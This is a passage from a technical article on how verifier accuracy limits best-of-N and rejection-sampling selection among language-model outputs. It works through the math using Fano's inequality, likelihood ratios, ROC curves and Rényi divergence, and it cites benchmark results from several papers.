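| 64 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.44 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
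| 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The cap is below 1 only for pools of 12 or more candidates. In large pools it is correct but far too high. At 1,024 candidates it is about 40 times too high, because the verifier accepts about 102 wrong candidates on average and gives no way to distinguish the correct one from them.

Accuracy stays steady as the pool grows only if the false positive rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. With a true positive rate of 0.9, an accuracy of 0.8 requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 60 for 16 candidates and about 1 in 4,300 for 1,024. The divergence in the second case is 10.4 bits, while the minimum from Fano's inequality is only 7.

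### Why the cap is so loose

Part of the gap in small pools comes from replacing I(J;S) with the divergence. At N = 16, the divergence is 2.54 bits, but the verdicts carry only 2.19 bits about J. Using 2.19 in the full inequality instead of the simple form lowers the cap from 0.88 to 0.75, still well above the exact accuracy of 0.46. At N = 1,024, the verdicts carry 2.53 bits, so the same corrections hardly change the cap, and the full inequality still gives a cap of 0.35.

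The rest of the gap comes from how the information is spread. Fano's inequality must hold for every kind of evidence, including evidence that sometimes identifies J completely and otherwise reveals nothing. A verifier that accepts a quarter of correct candidates and never accepts a wrong one provides this kind of evidence. With 1,024 candidates, it supplies 10 bits a quarter of the time, or 2.5 bits on average, and the selector succeeds 25% of the time. The verifier in the worked example supplies the same amount on average, but nearly all of that information only narrows the list from 1,024 candidates to about 103, which helps little when the selector can submit only one.

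Another measure, maximal leakage, is more closely tied to the chance that a single guess is correct. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) describes it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the probability of a correct guess, across everything one might want to guess about the hidden variable. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) contrasts it with Shannon's capacity, which concerns messages that a receiver can recover reliably. Maximal leakage counts any advantage in guessing, even if the guess remains unreliable.

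For a uniformly random J, the factor is N times the selection accuracy. It also equals the average, over pools in which every candidate is wrong, of the largest likelihood ratio in the pool. This gives a simple cap:

accuracy ≤ (largest possible likelihood ratio) / N

In the worked example, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the accuracy is at most 9/16 = 0.56 for 16 candidates and 9/1,024 = 0.0088 for 1,024. The second bound matches the exact accuracy to four decimal places.

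### Numerical scores and forced-choice experiments

Psychologists have long studied the same selection problem with numerical scores. In a forced-choice experiment, a listener might hear several bursts of noise and have to say which one also contains a faint tone. In the standard model, each burst has an internal score drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for noise alone and d for the burst with the tone, and the listener picks the burst with the highest score.

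Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, computed the probability of a correct choice from the exact formula, which for N candidates is

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. The first factor is the probability density of the correct candidate scoring x, and the second is the probability that all N − 1 wrong candidates score less. Integrating over x covers every score the correct candidate might get.

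The integral has no simple closed form for general N, but Green and Dai found that Φ((d − m)/σ) approximates it to within a quarter of a percentage point for the pool sizes they tried, up to 1,000. The constants m and σ depend only on the pool size, and m is the separation at which the selector is right half the time. For 16 candidates, m is 1.73 and σ is 1.14. For 1,000, they are 3.24 and 1.06.

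The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is d²/2 in natural units, or 0.72d² bits. Substituting this into Fano's inequality gives a minimum separation for any target accuracy. The table compares that minimum with the separation actually needed, calculated from Green and Dai's approximation.

| Candidates | Needed for 50% accuracy | Needed for 90% accuracy | Fano's minimum for 90% | √(2 ln N) |
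|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.73 | 3.19 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 3.89 | 2.63 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.60 | 3.32 | 3.72 |

The last column is the usual rule of thumb. The chance that one wrong candidate scores above x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the expected number above x in a pool of N drops to about one when x reaches √(2 ln N). The correct candidate must score about that far above the average wrong one to win. Fano's inequality gives the same expression, since solving 0.72d² = log₂ N gives d = √(2 ln N). For bell-curve scores, the information bound therefore grows at the right rate, unlike the bound for verdicts. A bell-curve score has no largest likelihood ratio, so a correct candidate can stand out however large the pool is.

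Reducing a verifier's scores to accept-or-reject verdicts can make selection much less accurate, as a comparison with the worked example shows. If the scores have a separation of 2.56 and the verifier accepts everything above the midpoint, its true positive rate is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.1. With 16 candidates, choosing by the highest score is right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for choosing by verdict. With 1,000 candidates, the rates are 26% and 0.9%. The divergence is 4.74 bits for the scores and 2.54 bits for the verdicts.

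*A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* shows that the best choice is the candidate with the largest likelihood ratio, and gives a version of the forced-choice formula for that case. This isn't always the candidate with the highest score. The two rules pick the same candidate when the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow equally wide bell curves. If the scores of wrong candidates are more spread out, an extremely high score may be a sign of a wrong answer.

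### A threshold in very large pools

Under Fano's inequality, scores that carry half of log₂ N bits could allow accuracy of up to about 50% in a very large pool. The actual limit for bell-curve scores is much stricter. *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA* (Niles-Weed and Zadik, 2020) proves this for a family of signal-recovery problems that includes this one. As N grows, if the separation is below √(2 ln N) by a fixed percentage, even a small one, the best estimate of the signal is no better than one that ignores the data. If the separation is slightly above √(2 ln N), recovery is almost perfect.

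Fano's inequality typically yields a "weak converse", in which the information required falls as the tolerated error rises. Scarlett and Cevher list this among the inequality's limitations. A "strong converse" shows that the full amount of information is necessary for any accuracy above zero.

The threshold becomes sharp only as the number of candidates grows toward infinity. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy rises from 10% at a separation of 1.88 to 90% at 4.60, and it is still about 28% with half the threshold information. For pools of the size developers usually draw, accuracy improves gradually as the verifier improves.

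The separation needed to find the correct answer also depends on the shape of the noise. In *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, Gao and Stoev (2018) cover a wide class of distributions whose tails fall off quickly. For Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than a bell curve does, the separation needed to find a single signal grows as ln N, compared with √(2 ln N) for a bell curve. With 1,000 candidates, that is 4.9 standard deviations compared with 3.7. They also prove that a suitable threshold finds the signal above these limits however the errors are correlated. For noise with much heavier tails, they show that thresholding has no sharp transition between failure and success.

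### When several candidates are correct

Fano's inequality limits how often a guess can match one particular hidden value. Selection is easier when several candidates are correct, because choosing any of them is a success.

Suppose that 4 of 16 candidates are correct and the verifier is perfect. Let J be one of the four, chosen at random. The verifier narrows 16 possibilities to 4, which provides 2 bits about J, and Fano's inequality caps the chance of naming J at (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Yet the selector submits a correct answer every time. The inequality still holds, since the selector names J only a quarter of the time, but it doesn't bound the chance of submitting a correct answer.

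Scarlett and Cevher give a version for approximate recovery, in which a guess counts as right if it is close enough to the hidden value. Let V be a hidden variable with M equally likely values, and let N_max be the largest number of those values for which any single guess would count as right. Then

accuracy ≤ (I(V;S) + 1) / log₂(M / N_max)

The proof changes the last step of the usual one. After a successful guess, up to N_max values may still be possible, so the amount of information that must be learned falls by log₂ N_max bits.

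To apply this to selection, let V be the set of correct candidates. If exactly k of the N candidates are correct and all sets of k candidates are equally likely to be V, each candidate belongs to a fraction k/N of those sets. The denominator is therefore log₂(N/k). With 4 correct candidates out of 16, the denominator is 2 bits, although identifying all 4 would take 10.8 bits.

This version can be too loose to be useful because the numerator counts information about every correct candidate, and the divergence argument now allows up to k × D(P₁‖P₀) bits. With 4 correct candidates among 1,024 and the verifier from the worked example, the cap on accuracy is 1.39, which rules nothing out because accuracy can't exceed 1. The exact accuracy is about 0.034.

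A tighter form comes from another proof that Scarlett and Cevher describe. It compares the real selector with one that receives scores from an unrelated pool and so succeeds with probability k/N. By the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, reaching an accuracy of a requires

a log₂(a / (k/N)) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / (1 − k/N)) ≤ I(V;S)

For 90% accuracy with 16 candidates, this requires 3.14 bits if one candidate is correct and 1.37 bits if four are.

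Finding every correct candidate is much harder than finding one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are correct and the scores follow bell curves. Gao and Stoev's limit for identifying all 100 without a mistake corresponds to a separation of about 7.3. Submitting one correct candidate only requires the highest-scoring of the 100 to outscore all 9,900 wrong ones, which takes a separation of about 1.3 by the same kind of large-pool estimate. In practice, the number of correct candidates varies from pool to pool, which affects how accuracy changes as a developer draws more candidates.

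### Questions about parts of an answer

So far the verifier has examined each candidate as a whole. If only one candidate in a large pool is correct, checking one candidate provides little information, even if the verifier is always right. With 64 candidates, the first candidate checked is wrong 63 times in 64, and the check provides 0.12 bits on average. A yes/no question that rules out half the pool provides 1 bit.

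Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) state this difference as a theorem in *Best-of-Evidence*. They consider answers made up of M factual claims, each either true or false. The pool has K = 2^M candidates, one for every combination of claims, and exactly one candidate has every claim right. The selector can ask about a single claim or a complete candidate, and the reply is always accurate.

Asking about each of the M claims identifies the correct candidate with certainty, so log₂ K questions are enough. With q checks of complete candidates, the probability of success is at most (q + 1)/K. The proof is short. The chance that the correct candidate is among the q checked is q/K. Otherwise K − q candidates remain equally likely, and a final guess is right with probability 1/(K − q). Adding the two cases gives

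q/K + ((K − q)/K) × 1/(K − q) = (q + 1)/K

For 64 candidates, 6 questions about claims guarantee success, while passing 95% by checking complete candidates takes 60.

No method that relies on yes/no replies can find the correct answer among K candidates with many fewer than log₂ K questions, because n replies carry at most n bits. Noisy replies increase the number of questions needed. Scarlett and Cevher calculate this increase for group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests them together. If 10% of results are wrong, each result provides at most 0.53 bits, so reliably finding one positive sample among 1,024 takes about 19 tests instead of 10.

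Zhang and colleagues also analyse noisy replies in a pool of 16 candidates, one for each true-or-false combination of four claims. If we ask about each claim once and each reply is right with probability ρ, the best choice is correct with probability ρ⁴. At ρ = 0.9, these four questions identify the correct candidate 66% of the time. Asking for one verdict on each of the 16 complete candidates, with the same reliability, identifies it only 46% of the time.

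The theorem depends on a pool that contains every combination of claims, and Zhang and colleagues note that real pools may not contain them all. Checking a claim helps only if the leading candidates disagree about it and the check is reliable. In the researchers' experiments, the checks were often unreliable. They generated 16 answers per question on four sets of medical image questions and used a larger model to check individual claims. That model's ordinary claim checks scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on an index where 0.5 means that a check cannot separate correct candidates from wrong ones. Its judgements of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72.

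The gains were correspondingly small. Their method, which could use both kinds of check, was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. It clearly beat random checking of claims on only one of the four sets. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them none of the 16 answers was correct.

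## What accuracy does selection reach as more candidates are drawn?

When a pool contains only one correct candidate, finding it gets harder as the pool grows. With 1,024 candidates, the verifier in the worked example finds it less than 1% of the time. When candidates are sampled from a language model, however, each has the same probability p of being correct, so a larger pool tends to contain more correct candidates as well as more wrong ones. Selection accuracy then rises with pool size up to a limit that depends on p and the verifier.

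### How acceptance changes the odds

The limit follows from the odds rule. A new candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p × TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted candidate is correct:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

This is Bayes' rule written in odds, and *Odds Law* proves it that way. In the worked example, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 9. A rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 36.

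The rule also gives the likelihood ratio required for a target precision. At a base rate of 0.2, a precision of 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 36, and 99% requires 396. With a true positive rate of 0.9, the false positive rate must be 1 in 40 for 90% precision and 1 in 440 for 99%. Harder problems have lower base rates, so they require a higher likelihood ratio for the same precision. A likelihood ratio of 9 gives a precision of 90% at a base rate of 0.5, but only 32% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01.

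### The success formula

Suppose a program draws N candidates for one problem and submits one of those the verifier accepts, chosen at random. If the verifier accepts none, the program submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let a be the probability that a candidate is both accepted and correct, and s the probability that it is accepted. The probability of success is

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

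The first factor is the precision, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. They multiply because the candidates are independent once the problem is fixed, so the verdicts on the others give no information about the one submitted. Iyengar proves the formula by giving each candidate a random arrival time and submitting the first accepted one to arrive. The proof also covers pools drawn from several generators.

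In the worked example, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. The table compares the success rate with coverage.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.69 |

The success rate starts at 0.18, below the base rate, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct candidate and the program then has nothing to submit. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI agents to fix. With one attempt per bug, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs, but submitting only patches that a language-model verifier scored at 0.5 or higher fixed 25.1%. The program can avoid this loss by submitting a rejected candidate when it has no other. In the worked example, its accuracy then starts at 0.20 and rises to the same limit of 0.69.

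Each extra candidate reduces the remaining distance to the limit by 26%, so 16 candidates come within 1% of it. No rule that uses only the verdicts can do better, because every accepted candidate has the same 69% chance of being correct, however many others the verifier has accepted.

Each candidate's verdict adds 0.358 bits of information, so 32 verdicts provide more than 11 bits in total. But each verdict is about a different candidate, and only one candidate can be submitted, so drawing more candidates doesn't increase the information about the one submitted.

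Rejecting correct candidates increases the number of samples needed, while accepting wrong ones lowers the accuracy limit. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts only 9% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is still 9 and its limit is still 0.69, but it needs about 183 candidates to get as close to the limit as the original verifier does with 16. If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the limit is 1 even if it rejects most correct ones.

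### When a verdict helps selection but not judgement

The medical test from Benish improved selection but not judgements of individual candidates. When the base rate p is below 0.5, the best rule without a verifier is to call every candidate wrong. An acceptance changes that judgement only if it makes the candidate more likely correct than wrong. By the odds rule, this requires a likelihood ratio above (1 − p)/p, which is 4 at a base rate of 0.2, while selection benefits from any ratio above 1.

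Consider a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 1,000 candidates at a base rate of 0.2, it accepts 180 correct ones and 240 wrong ones, and rejects 20 correct ones and 560 wrong ones. The uncertainty about a candidate falls from 0.72 to 0.54 bits, so a verdict provides 0.18 bits. Someone who believes every verdict makes 260 errors, while someone who ignores the verifier and calls everything wrong makes 200. The Bayes error therefore stays at 0.20. (Fano's inequality allows it to be as low as 0.12.)

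Using the same verdicts to select a candidate can more than double accuracy. An accepted candidate is correct with probability 180/420, or 0.43. With four candidates, a program that picks an accepted one, or a rejected one if all four are rejected, is right 38% of the time. Its accuracy approaches 43% as more candidates are drawn.

### Scores and the start of the ROC curve

A selector can be much stricter with numerical scores than with a fixed verdict. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy of two ways of using scores, best-of-N and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and submits the first whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

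For rejection sampling, the accuracy is the precision at the threshold, and the average number of draws is 1/s. For best-of-N, the accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve. Let T(F) be the true positive rate at a false positive rate of F. Then

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The formula calculates the chance that a wrong candidate wins. For a given wrong candidate, F is the share of wrong candidates that score higher, and every value of F between 0 and 1 is equally likely. ψ(F) is the probability that another candidate, whether wrong or correct, scores lower than the given one. A wrong candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower, and any of the N candidates could be the winner.

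When N is large, ψ(F)^(N − 1) is negligible except where F is close to zero. Only the start of the curve then matters. If T(0) = 0 and the curve leaves the origin with slope L, both methods approach the same accuracy:

limit = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

This is the odds rule with L as the likelihood ratio. The slope at the origin is the rate at which correct candidates receive the highest scores, divided by the rate for wrong candidates. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong candidate can, the limiting accuracy is 1.

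A verifier that only accepts or rejects has an ROC curve made of two straight lines, from the origin to the point (FPR, TPR) and from there to (1, 1). In the worked example, the first line has a slope of 9, which again gives a limit of 0.69. Many numerical scores behave the same way at the top of their range. If a language model grades answers from 0 to 10 and gives some wrong answers a 10, then with enough candidates best-of-N chooses at random among the 10s. Iyengar proves that for discrete scores, accuracy approaches the precision at the highest level any candidate reaches.

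Scores that follow bell curves have no such limit. In Benish's medical test, the two groups' results were one standard deviation apart and the base rate was 0.2. Reducing the results to verdicts limits selection accuracy to 0.39. Using the numbers themselves, a selector can keep raising the threshold:

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average wrong candidate) | Average draws | Accuracy |
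|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 178 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3,386 | 0.91 |

Accuracy approaches 1, but each further gain takes many more draws than the last. The calculation also assumes that the scores still follow the bell curves far out in the tails, where a developer would rarely have enough data to check this.

Rejection sampling reaches the common limit with fewer draws than best-of-N. In the worked example, drawing until the verifier accepts takes 3.8 candidates on average and is right 69% of the time, while best-of-4 is right 49% of the time. Best-of-N keeps drawing after an acceptable candidate has appeared, and it stops after N draws even if none has. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. However, rejection sampling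 takes an unpredictable number of draws, and they are difficult to run in parallel.

### Why small pools do not predict large ones

With two candidates, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the base rate and the area under the ROC curve, A:

accuracy with two candidates = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

With two candidates, both are correct with probability p². One is correct and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier then scores the correct one higher with probability A, the area under its ROC curve. Verifiers with the same area therefore reach the same accuracy with two candidates, though their limiting accuracies as more candidates are drawn can differ widely. The three verifiers in the table all have an area of 0.9, and the base rate p is 0.2. The selector picks a candidate at random when the verifier accepts none of them.

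| Candidates | TPR 1, FPR 0.2 | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | TPR 0.8, FPR 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any verifier with a limit below 1 and any pool size n, there is another verifier with a limit of 0 and a third with a limit of 1, both with almost the same accuracy as the first for every pool up to n. Accuracy can fall to 0 if, for example, one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer to which the verifier gives its highest possible score, above every correct answer. A pool of 8 will contain such a candidate less than 1% of the time, so a small experiment would almost certainly miss the problem. A pool of 10,000 will nearly always contain one, and the selector will submit it.

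If the ROC curve is concave, this kind of collapse cannot happen, because accuracy never falls as the pool grows. Even so, accuracy at the budgets tested is not a useful guide to accuracy at larger ones. With rejection sampling, if accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, it could either improve no further or eventually reach 100%.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The verifiers were language models that reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 0 to 10. In most runs, the score was the average of five attempts. For each of a few questions, the researchers generated 1,000 answers, estimated every verifier's ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated selection. The predictions matched closely. On one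 GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy with up to three candidates, but their accuracies diverged with more. Because the same answers supplied both the curves and the simulations, the match confirms the formulas but does not show how well a curve from one sample predicts results on another.

The formulas apply to one question at a time, but the main patterns also appeared across the full test sets. Rejection sampling, capped at 25 draws per question, was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but the difference disappeared as that average grew. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few draws, but their performance differed clearly with more.

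Iyengar had the same problem when forecasting best-of-N accuracy on SWE-Bench Verified. The forecast for 16 attempts depended heavily on the shape of the highest scores. It was 5 percentage points too high with the tails found in the data and 7 points too low with bell-curve tails. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, which was less than a single call to one judge achieved.

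### A grader with flipped verdicts

Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit further. Hou's experiment with flipped verdicts shows the size of this drop, because the grader's error rates were known exactly. The table gives the results at each noise level for 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The first prediction applies the success formula as if every question had the average base rate of 0.209.

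| Verdicts flipped | Likelihood ratio | Measured accuracy | Predicted, equal difficulty | Predicted, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.772 | 1.00 | 0.77 (fitted) |
| 10% | 9 | 0.531 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.287 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.211 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The equal-difficulty predictions are too high because precision is a concave function of the base rate. In the worked example, raising the base rate from 0 to 0.2 increases precision from 0 to 0.69, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 0.17. Hard questions therefore lose more precision than easy ones gain, so the average precision over questions is lower than the precision at the average base rate.

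The last column allows for this by assuming that the questions' base rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The average base rate of 0.209 and the coverage of 0.772 are enough to fix the curve. Averaging the precision over the curve gives 0.52 and 0.32 for the two intermediate noise levels, without using the results for those levels. The measured values are 0.531 and 0.287, so varying difficulty and the odds rule account for most of the measured precision.

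Hou also tried a check that looked only for the required answer tags. Selection with this check was right 21.3% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random. On a separate set of test questions, all the correct answers had the tags, but so did 93% of the wrong ones, giving a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. A majority vote, which needs no verifier, was right 45.5% of the time. That was better than selection using the grader with 30% of its verdicts flipped, but worse than with 10% flipped.

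Hou found that the noisy grader did less damage as the reward for training the model than as the check for selecting answers. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from an exact grader, while selection kept 57% of its possible improvement. Training averages the reward over many answers, so random flips mostly cancel out.

Training may still be subject to the limit on selection. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is a pass or fail verdict, the best possible result of training approaches rejection sampling with the same verifier as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks. Its accuracy therefore approaches the verifier's precision. Hou's flips had no pattern that a model could learn to exploit in 80 training steps, but a real verifier's mistakes often have one. Hou leaves open whether the result carries over to learned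 reward models, whose errors are correlated.

### When a late acceptance is a bad sign

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described the ceiling for a model that rewrites a program until it passes a set of unit tests. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. No number of attempts will let a weaker model match a stronger one if the weaker model's passing programs are correct less often than the stronger model's first attempts.

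The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it passed a much larger set of hidden tests. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. The effect came largely from tasks with poor unit tests.

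The term "false positive rate" can cause confusion here because it can mean either the share of passing programs that are wrong or the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs are wrong when the model is weaker. Iyengar, using the same data, found that a wrong program is more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models also write so many more correct programs that their passing programs are still more reliable.

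The number of attempts before a program passes is also evidence of how hard the problem is. Suppose we use the verifier from the worked example on a set of problems, half of them easy, with a base rate of 0.5, and half hard, with a base rate of 0.01. The first accepted answer is correct with probability 0.75 if it comes on the first attempt, 0.34 if it comes on the fifth, and 0.10 if it comes on the tenth. An easy problem rarely takes ten attempts, so by then the problem is almost certainly hard and the acceptance is probably a mistake.

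*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examines data used to train mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted and found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language-model judges given the same task underestimated the verifier's errors.

If a wrong submission does harm, there can be a best number of attempts even when computation is unlimited. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one −c, and no submission 0. Submitting an accepted answer is then worthwhile only if it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and in the example with easy and hard problems a program should give up after three attempts. With c = 4 the threshold is 0.8, and the program should not submit even an answer accepted on the first attempt.

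Stroebl and colleagues found similar results on HumanEval by replaying 200 recorded attempts per task in random order. An early version of their paper, *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), reports that with a penalty of 4 for a false positive, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. False positives increased much more steeply for some models than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

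### The gap between coverage and selection

Interest in drawing very large pools grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that coverage, the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve, keeps rising over thousands of samples. The paper also found many problems that the model rarely answers correctly, and warned that unit tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. The difference between coverage and the accuracy of the submitted answers is the accuracy lost to imperfect selection.

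Coverage grows more slowly than the average base rate would imply, because problems vary in difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this variation always keeps coverage below 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average base rate and N, the number of samples, is at least 2. In Iyengar's example from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage with ten samples if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

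Even so, selection falls further behind coverage as more candidates are drawn. Bay and Yearick measured the gap for a vote, in which the selector submits the most common answer. With 10,000 recorded samples per GSM8K problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage reached 100%, while the vote levelled off at 87%. For a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, with 256 samples per problem, coverage reached 88%, while the vote stopped improving at about 45% after roughly 64 samples. More samples don't help the vote on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

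*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simple example to separate the chance that the pool contains the right answer from the chance that the selector chooses it. One of M actions is right, and neither the generator nor the selector has any information about which. If the generator proposes actions at random, the right one is more likely to be in the pool as more samples are drawn. The selector's chance of choosing it stays at 1/M, because the samples contain no information about which action is right.

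Better verifiers can narrow the gap between coverage and selection accuracy, but they have not closed it in every field. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that on 441 hard geometry problems, the gap widened from 22 to 31 percentage points when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. With 16 samples, coverage was 69% and the selected answer was right 38% of the time. Stronger generators, trained verifiers and combinations of verifiers improved accuracy somewhat, but it remained far below coverage in every case.

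Part of such a gap may come from answers that are right by luck. In the geometry study, a language-model critic examined the reasoning behind 195 correct answers, without knowing which answers were correct, and judged most of it faulty. These answers still count toward coverage, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the key. A verifier that checks the reasoning would reject many of them, and its measured accuracy would fall even though its verdicts on the reasoning were right.

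## Why can verifiers with equal mutual information select differently?

Mutual information does not determine how often a selector submits a correct candidate, as three verifiers from the earlier comparison of Bayes errors show. Each provides about 0.358 bits per verdict at a base rate of 0.2. The strict verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the lenient verifier never rejects a correct one, and the balanced verifier is the one from the worked example.

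| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Information (bits) | Bayes error | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.632 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0.208 | 0.358 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

As the pool grows, selection accuracy approaches the verifier's precision. Out of every 1,000 candidates, the lenient verifier accepts 200 correct ones and 166 wrong ones, so its accuracy limit is 200/366, or about 0.55.

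The ranking is different in small pools. Here the selector picks a candidate at random if the verifier accepts none.

| Candidates | Strict | Balanced | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The balanced verifier is the most accurate for pools of two to five candidates, and the strict verifier is the most accurate for larger pools. With two candidates, the strict verifier rejects both 76% of the time, and the selector then has to guess. Iyengar proves that if a selector submits only accepted candidates, false acceptances lower its success rate by at most N times the false positive rate, where N is the number of candidates. When that rate is low and the pool is small, verifier errors therefore lower the success rate mainly through rejected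 correct candidates.

### Average evidence and the strongest evidence

Benish's measure of the information in a single result shows where each verifier's 0.358 bits come from.

| Verifier | Bits per acceptance | Bits per rejection | Share of information from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.32 | 0.07 | 18% |
| Balanced | 0.82 | 0.20 | 41% |
| Lenient | 0.42 | 0.32 | 57% |

In a large pool, the selector almost always has an accepted candidate to submit. Its accuracy then depends on how much more likely the verifier is to accept a correct candidate than an incorrect one (the likelihood ratio of an acceptance), and hardly at all on how often the verifier accepts candidates overall. More reliable rejections do not raise the limit on accuracy if this ratio stays the same.

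For a verifier with many scores, the odds rule gives the limit if we use the largest likelihood ratio of any score. This assumes that the selector prefers the score with that ratio. Ordinary best-of-N prefers the highest score, and Iyengar notes that it is an empirical question whether the top scores are more precise than acceptances are on average.

Rényi divergence puts the average and the largest ratio on one scale. For two distributions P and R, the divergence of order α is

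D_α(P‖R) = (1/(α − 1)) log₂ Σ P(x)^α R(x)^(1 − α)

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio P/R, where P is the distribution of scores for correct candidates and R is the distribution for wrong candidates. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so the limiting odds are 2^(D_∞) × p/(1 − p). The table gives the divergences in bits.

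| Order α | Strict | Balanced | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 2.27 |
| 1 (KL) | infinite | 2.54 | 2.27 |
| 2 | infinite | 3.02 | 2.27 |
| Infinite | infinite | 3.17 | 2.27 |

The lenient verifier has the largest divergence at order 1/2, while at infinite order the verifiers rank in the same order by divergence as by accuracy limit. The lenient verifier's divergence is the same at every order because that verifier gives every correct candidate the same verdict. The Arimoto-Rényi entropy of infinite order gives the Bayes error exactly but not the accuracy limit, because it averages over scores.

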